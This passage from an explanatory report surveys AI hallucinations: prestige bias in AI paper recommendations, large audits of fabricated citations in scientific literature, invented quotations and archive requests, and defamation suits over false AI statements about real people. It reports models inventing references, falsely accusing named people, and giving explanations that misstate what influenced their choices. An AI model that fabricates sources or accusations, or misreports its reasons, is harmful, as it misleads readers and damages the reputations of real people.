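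A preference for prestige can be reasonable, because a reader who has only an abstract can't check the methods, and a respected journal is some evidence that somebody else did. Jinadu and colleagues count any change as bias because the request was for the paper that best addressed the question. They accept that it would not be bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. When someone is looking for experts, a preference for prestige may mean that a newcomer with the most relevant paper loses a place to a better-known author.

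Telling the models to ignore prestige helped only partly. A strongly worded instruction to judge the abstract alone reduced the share of recommendations that changed from 44% to 31%. A milder one had no clear effect overall, and the three commercial models changed their recommendations slightly more often with it than without. The models' explanations improved much more than their choices did. With the strong instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 32% to 8%, so a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether an author's fame affected its choice.

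The researchers supplied all ten papers in the prompt, so the models in this test didn't search. In a real search, the search engine selects which papers the model sees, and any preference for well-known authors at that stage would add to the model's own.

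## False names in published work

If nobody checks a chatbot's answer, its false names can end up in print, as they did in the Chicago Sun-Times. Counting how often this happens in newspapers is hard because no index lists the people they quote. Scientific papers are easier to audit because each one lists its references, which a program can look up.

### Counting references that match nothing

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

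Their program searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found 95.1% of them. Most of the failures came from references to websites and other nonacademic sources, or from titles the program had misread, rather than from false references. After dealing with both problems, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that still had no match.

Some of the references that remained are real works that no database covers, so Zhao and colleagues don't label any single reference a hallucination. The unmatched share was fairly steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the normal error rate and count only the excess. If 10 of every 1,000 references matched nothing before chatbots and 14 do now, they would attribute four of the 14 to chatbots but couldn't tell which four.

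The estimates for August 2025, the last month of data, were:

| Source | Excess share of references | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

From these trends, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. The estimate is less precise than it looks because it depends on two extrapolations. They assumed that the trends continued through December, and they checked only a tenth of the PubMed Central papers, which account for almost two thirds of the August total. That sample has about 280,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that is roughly 750, so they seem to have multiplied that number by about ten.

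The researchers consider the estimate a lower bound, because their matching allows for misspelled titles and does not check for any other kind of error. The estimate probably also misses some false references that have spread, because the researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers cited it. The nonexistent paper that Tay investigated had 43 citations there.

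In most of the affected papers, only a small share of the references are false. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references have no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half have no match rose by only 0.1 points. Most of these papers therefore differ from the Zenodo records, which were entirely fabricated.

### Who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues also looked up the authors named in arXiv references. They couldn't tell which references were hallucinated, so they gave each unmatched one a probability of being hallucinated, which would be 4 in 14, or 29%, in the example above. They then estimated how much the credited authors differ as this probability rises.

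Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to match any author's profile, so some are probably invented, though this figure doesn't show how many. The names that did match belonged to authors with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors cited in real references from the same field and month. The male share was also 6.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies about 91% compared with about 84% for real references.

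This fits the models' tendency to list prominent people as experts, but the matching could explain part of it. If a model makes up a "J. Wang" who works on neural networks, the name may match a real and very productive J. Wang by chance. Zhao and colleagues accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the author's earlier work. That removes many accidental matches, but productive authors have written about more subjects, so they are still the most likely to be matched by chance.

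The real references in the affected papers also favored prominent authors, but chatbots may not be the cause. The last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and newcomers may cite famous work because they don't know the rest of the field. The comparison matched papers by date, field and number of references, but not by the authors' experience. If chatbots did cause the pattern, it would matter far more than the false references, because there are so many more real ones.

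Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that the cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature* and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said a language model's suggestion had caused the error. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

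### Are language models the cause?

The timing of the hallucinated references and their pattern across fields both suggest that they come from language models. Zhao and colleagues used the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how much each subfield uses language models for writing. Subfields with more use had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with more use also had more hallucinated references.

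Other explanations could account for part of the rise. Databases take time to add new works, so papers from 2025 may cite more works that are real but not yet listed. Hurried authors may also both use chatbots and neglect their references, in which case chatbot use would be a sign of carelessness rather than the cause of the errors. Neither explains the rise well on its own. Slow indexing wouldn't particularly affect papers that read as if a model helped write them, and careless authors existed before 2023, when the share of unmatched references was steady.

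Use of language models for writing grew quickly in early 2023, but the steepest rise in hallucinated references began in mid-2024. This delay is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came from newer tools that search the web and insert citations automatically. They don't test this, and it would mean that web search led to more false references in print, perhaps because people trusted the references more.

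Language models are very probably the main cause of the rise, but that doesn't establish what happened in any one paper. A company reported false references in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes the organizers, who pointed out in response that an author may give a model a partial description of a real work and ask it to format the reference. In that case, the author may have read the work before the model garbled the reference.

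In *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, Bove (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University who works on AI, used a tool to polish a manuscript. The tool inserted a fabricated source, which the journal noticed.

### What moderators and journals catch

By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted manuscripts. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations passed moderation. The moderators don't systematically check references, so that share depends mainly on how many weak manuscripts they reject for other reasons.

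Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Journals may catch more than the other 15% or so, because the comparison includes only preprints that were eventually published and leaves out any that journals turned away because of their references.

Journals reject some manuscripts that contain fake references. Alison Johnston, an editor of a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month for this reason. Grounded AI, a company that checks references for publishers, flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Journals may therefore stop many bad manuscripts but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

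A librarian at a hospital in Sheffield looked for two references from a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* and found that 12 of its 14 references didn't exist. The author told Retraction Watch that AI tools had added false sources during drafting. She said she had kept some to verify later and then submitted the wrong version. She supplied a corrected list of 21 sources, but Retraction Watch could verify four of them.

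### Why the audits disagree

Topaz's own close call led to another large audit. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 for *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*. They checked only the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed ID, which identifies a paper in the PubMed database. When an ID led to a different paper, they searched four databases for the cited title and classified the reference as fabricated if none had it.

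The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 and found that the classification was right 91% of the time, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are real. The audit didn't measure how many fabricated references it missed.

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about a tenfold increase from 2023. The twelvefold increase reported in headlines refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to about 51 in the last quarter of 2025 and 57 in early 2026.

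Zhao and colleagues' figure for biomedical papers is far higher. An excess of 0.27% is roughly 14 hallucinated references per 100 papers, at about 51 references per paper. The Lancet audit found about one per 200 papers a few months later, so the two rates differ by a factor of more than 25.

The PubMed ID is probably the main reason for the gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no ID of its own, so the Lancet audit included a false reference only if it carried another paper's ID. The audit never checked false references without an ID, so its figure is best read as a minimum. Some of the gap may also arise because Topaz and colleagues took care to exclude real papers with garbled titles, while a badly garbled title could count toward the excess that Zhao and colleagues measured.

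Both audits depend on titles, so they would miss a real paper credited to the wrong people. GPT-4.1's reference to *Switch Transformers*, described earlier, had a real title and a largely false author list, and would have passed both. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) count such cases in *Phantom References*. Their program, RefChecker, looks for works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, and ignores small errors such as a wrong year. They ran it on papers accepted at four computer science conferences. In 2025, about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references.

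For comparison, the company GPTZero found hallucinated citations in at least 53 of the NeurIPS papers from that year, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 1% of them, even though a paper needed only one false citation to be counted.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested RefChecker on 104 references that they had verified by hand. It caught 32 of the 33 faulty ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The false alarm rate in the conference study must have been far lower, since that study flagged less than 1% of references at most conferences. But even a low rate would matter. If the program wrongly flags 0.5% of good references at random, almost 4% of flawless papers with 60 references will have at least two flags. The increase in cases at several of the conferences after ChatGPT's release suggests that many are genuine, but the "one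 in 20" figure holds only if false alarms are very rare.

For Naddaf and Quill's article in *Nature*, Grounded AI's program ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s staff checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of those 100, 65 had at least one reference that seemed not to exist.

| Audit | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Titles that match nothing, above the level before chatbots | 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, August 2025 |
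| Topaz and colleagues | Titles that match nothing, among references with a PubMed ID | 1 in 458 papers, 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill | References that staff could not find, in the 100 most suspicious publications | About 1 in 60 publications, 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Works that don't exist, and author lists that are substantially wrong | About 1 in 20 papers with at least two, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 |

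If the *Nature* rate held for all roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The true figure could be higher, since nobody checked the publications below the top 100. But some of the 65 publications may contain only human mistakes, so the number with references invented by AI could be lower.

Checking suspicious references by hand usually shows that most are not fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found that most were valid variants or ordinary errors. It still confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, most of them from one 2026 conference, where 2.3% of papers were affected.

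### Quotations, archives and a false accusation

Outside science, individual cases have been documented but rarely counted. In May 2026, The New York Times found more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth. Bove reports that Rosenbaum had disclosed his use of AI tools in the acknowledgments, and that he called the episode a warning about AI-assisted research. Checking a database can rarely expose misattributions of this kind.

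Archivists receive requests for sources that don't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that chatbots send people to its archives for invented records. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives the *Journal of International Relief* as an example of a nonexistent journal. The Library of Virginia estimates that 15% of the reference questions it receives by email are written by ChatGPT. Sarah Falls, who works there, said it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist than that a published work doesn't. A failed search can also arouse suspicion, and according to heise online's *AI: Fabricated Source Information Burdens Archives and Libraries*, the Red Cross felt it necessary to state that a missing document does not mean it is withholding information.

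Wrongly listing a real person can do more harm than inventing one. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely included Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, in a list of legal scholars accused of sexual harassment. No one had accused him of this, and the newspaper article ChatGPT cited does not exist. Such an error can ruin someone's reputation when the list is of people accused of wrongdoing, whereas in a list of experts it would only name someone who doesn't fit.

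### Defamation claims

The first US ruling of this kind went to the company. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for the company on three independent grounds, which Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out:

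- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- Walters had no damages to recover.

On the second ground, Walters argued that it was negligent to release a program known to make things up. The court answered that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters also counted as a public figure. In US law a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

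*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, cautions that the case was too weak to settle much, since Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm. Riehl was also an unusual reader, because he knew that ChatGPT invents things, had seen its warnings, and found within 90 minutes that the claim was false. The post adds that if such warnings are enough to defeat a defamation suit, there is little point in suing. AEI, a think tank, sees a benefit in the ruling because it rewards companies for being open about their products' flaws. But the warnings are shown to the user, and the person named in the output may never see them.

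A year later, in July, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss a similar case in Delaware, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The activist Robby Starbuck had sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including that he had a criminal record. Starbuck says they are all fabricated, and Google does not contend that they are true.

Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, when it knew which warnings Riehl had seen. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck also says he had warned Google, whose legal department received two letters from him in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements, although the court has not seen what they said.

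Part of Starbuck's case is much weaker as evidence. The complaint cites output from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had engineered a bias against him. Google objected that Starbuck can't call the AI unreliable and then rely on its output about itself. Google is surely right on the technical point. A language model has no record of who read its answers unless other software supplies one, and an exact figure is the kind of detail that models make up. Adams allowed the claim because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether it could possibly be true, but called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational". The ruling does not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google conceded for the sake of argument that it can be.

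Two other US cases concern AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. James Keene, an author, says the summaries falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain the claim. Google argued that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact, according to Mealey's *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn't Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (2026). A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. In October, Keene added that the false statements had continued until late September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

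Unlike Walters, the other plaintiff, the solar company Wolf River Electric, has evidence of harm. It says that customers canceled contracts after an AI Overview included the false claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the company is seeking more than $100 million and that the case returned to a state court in January 2026.

In a preliminary ruling in 2026, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims. It also found that such summaries have no free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them, according to the magazine Security Management. Google said it would appeal.

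None of these rulings awards damages, and defamation law would not cover most of the errors on a list of experts. An invented professor has no reputation to damage, and Cabanac would not have much of a claim over a reference that falsely credited him with a paper in *Nature*.
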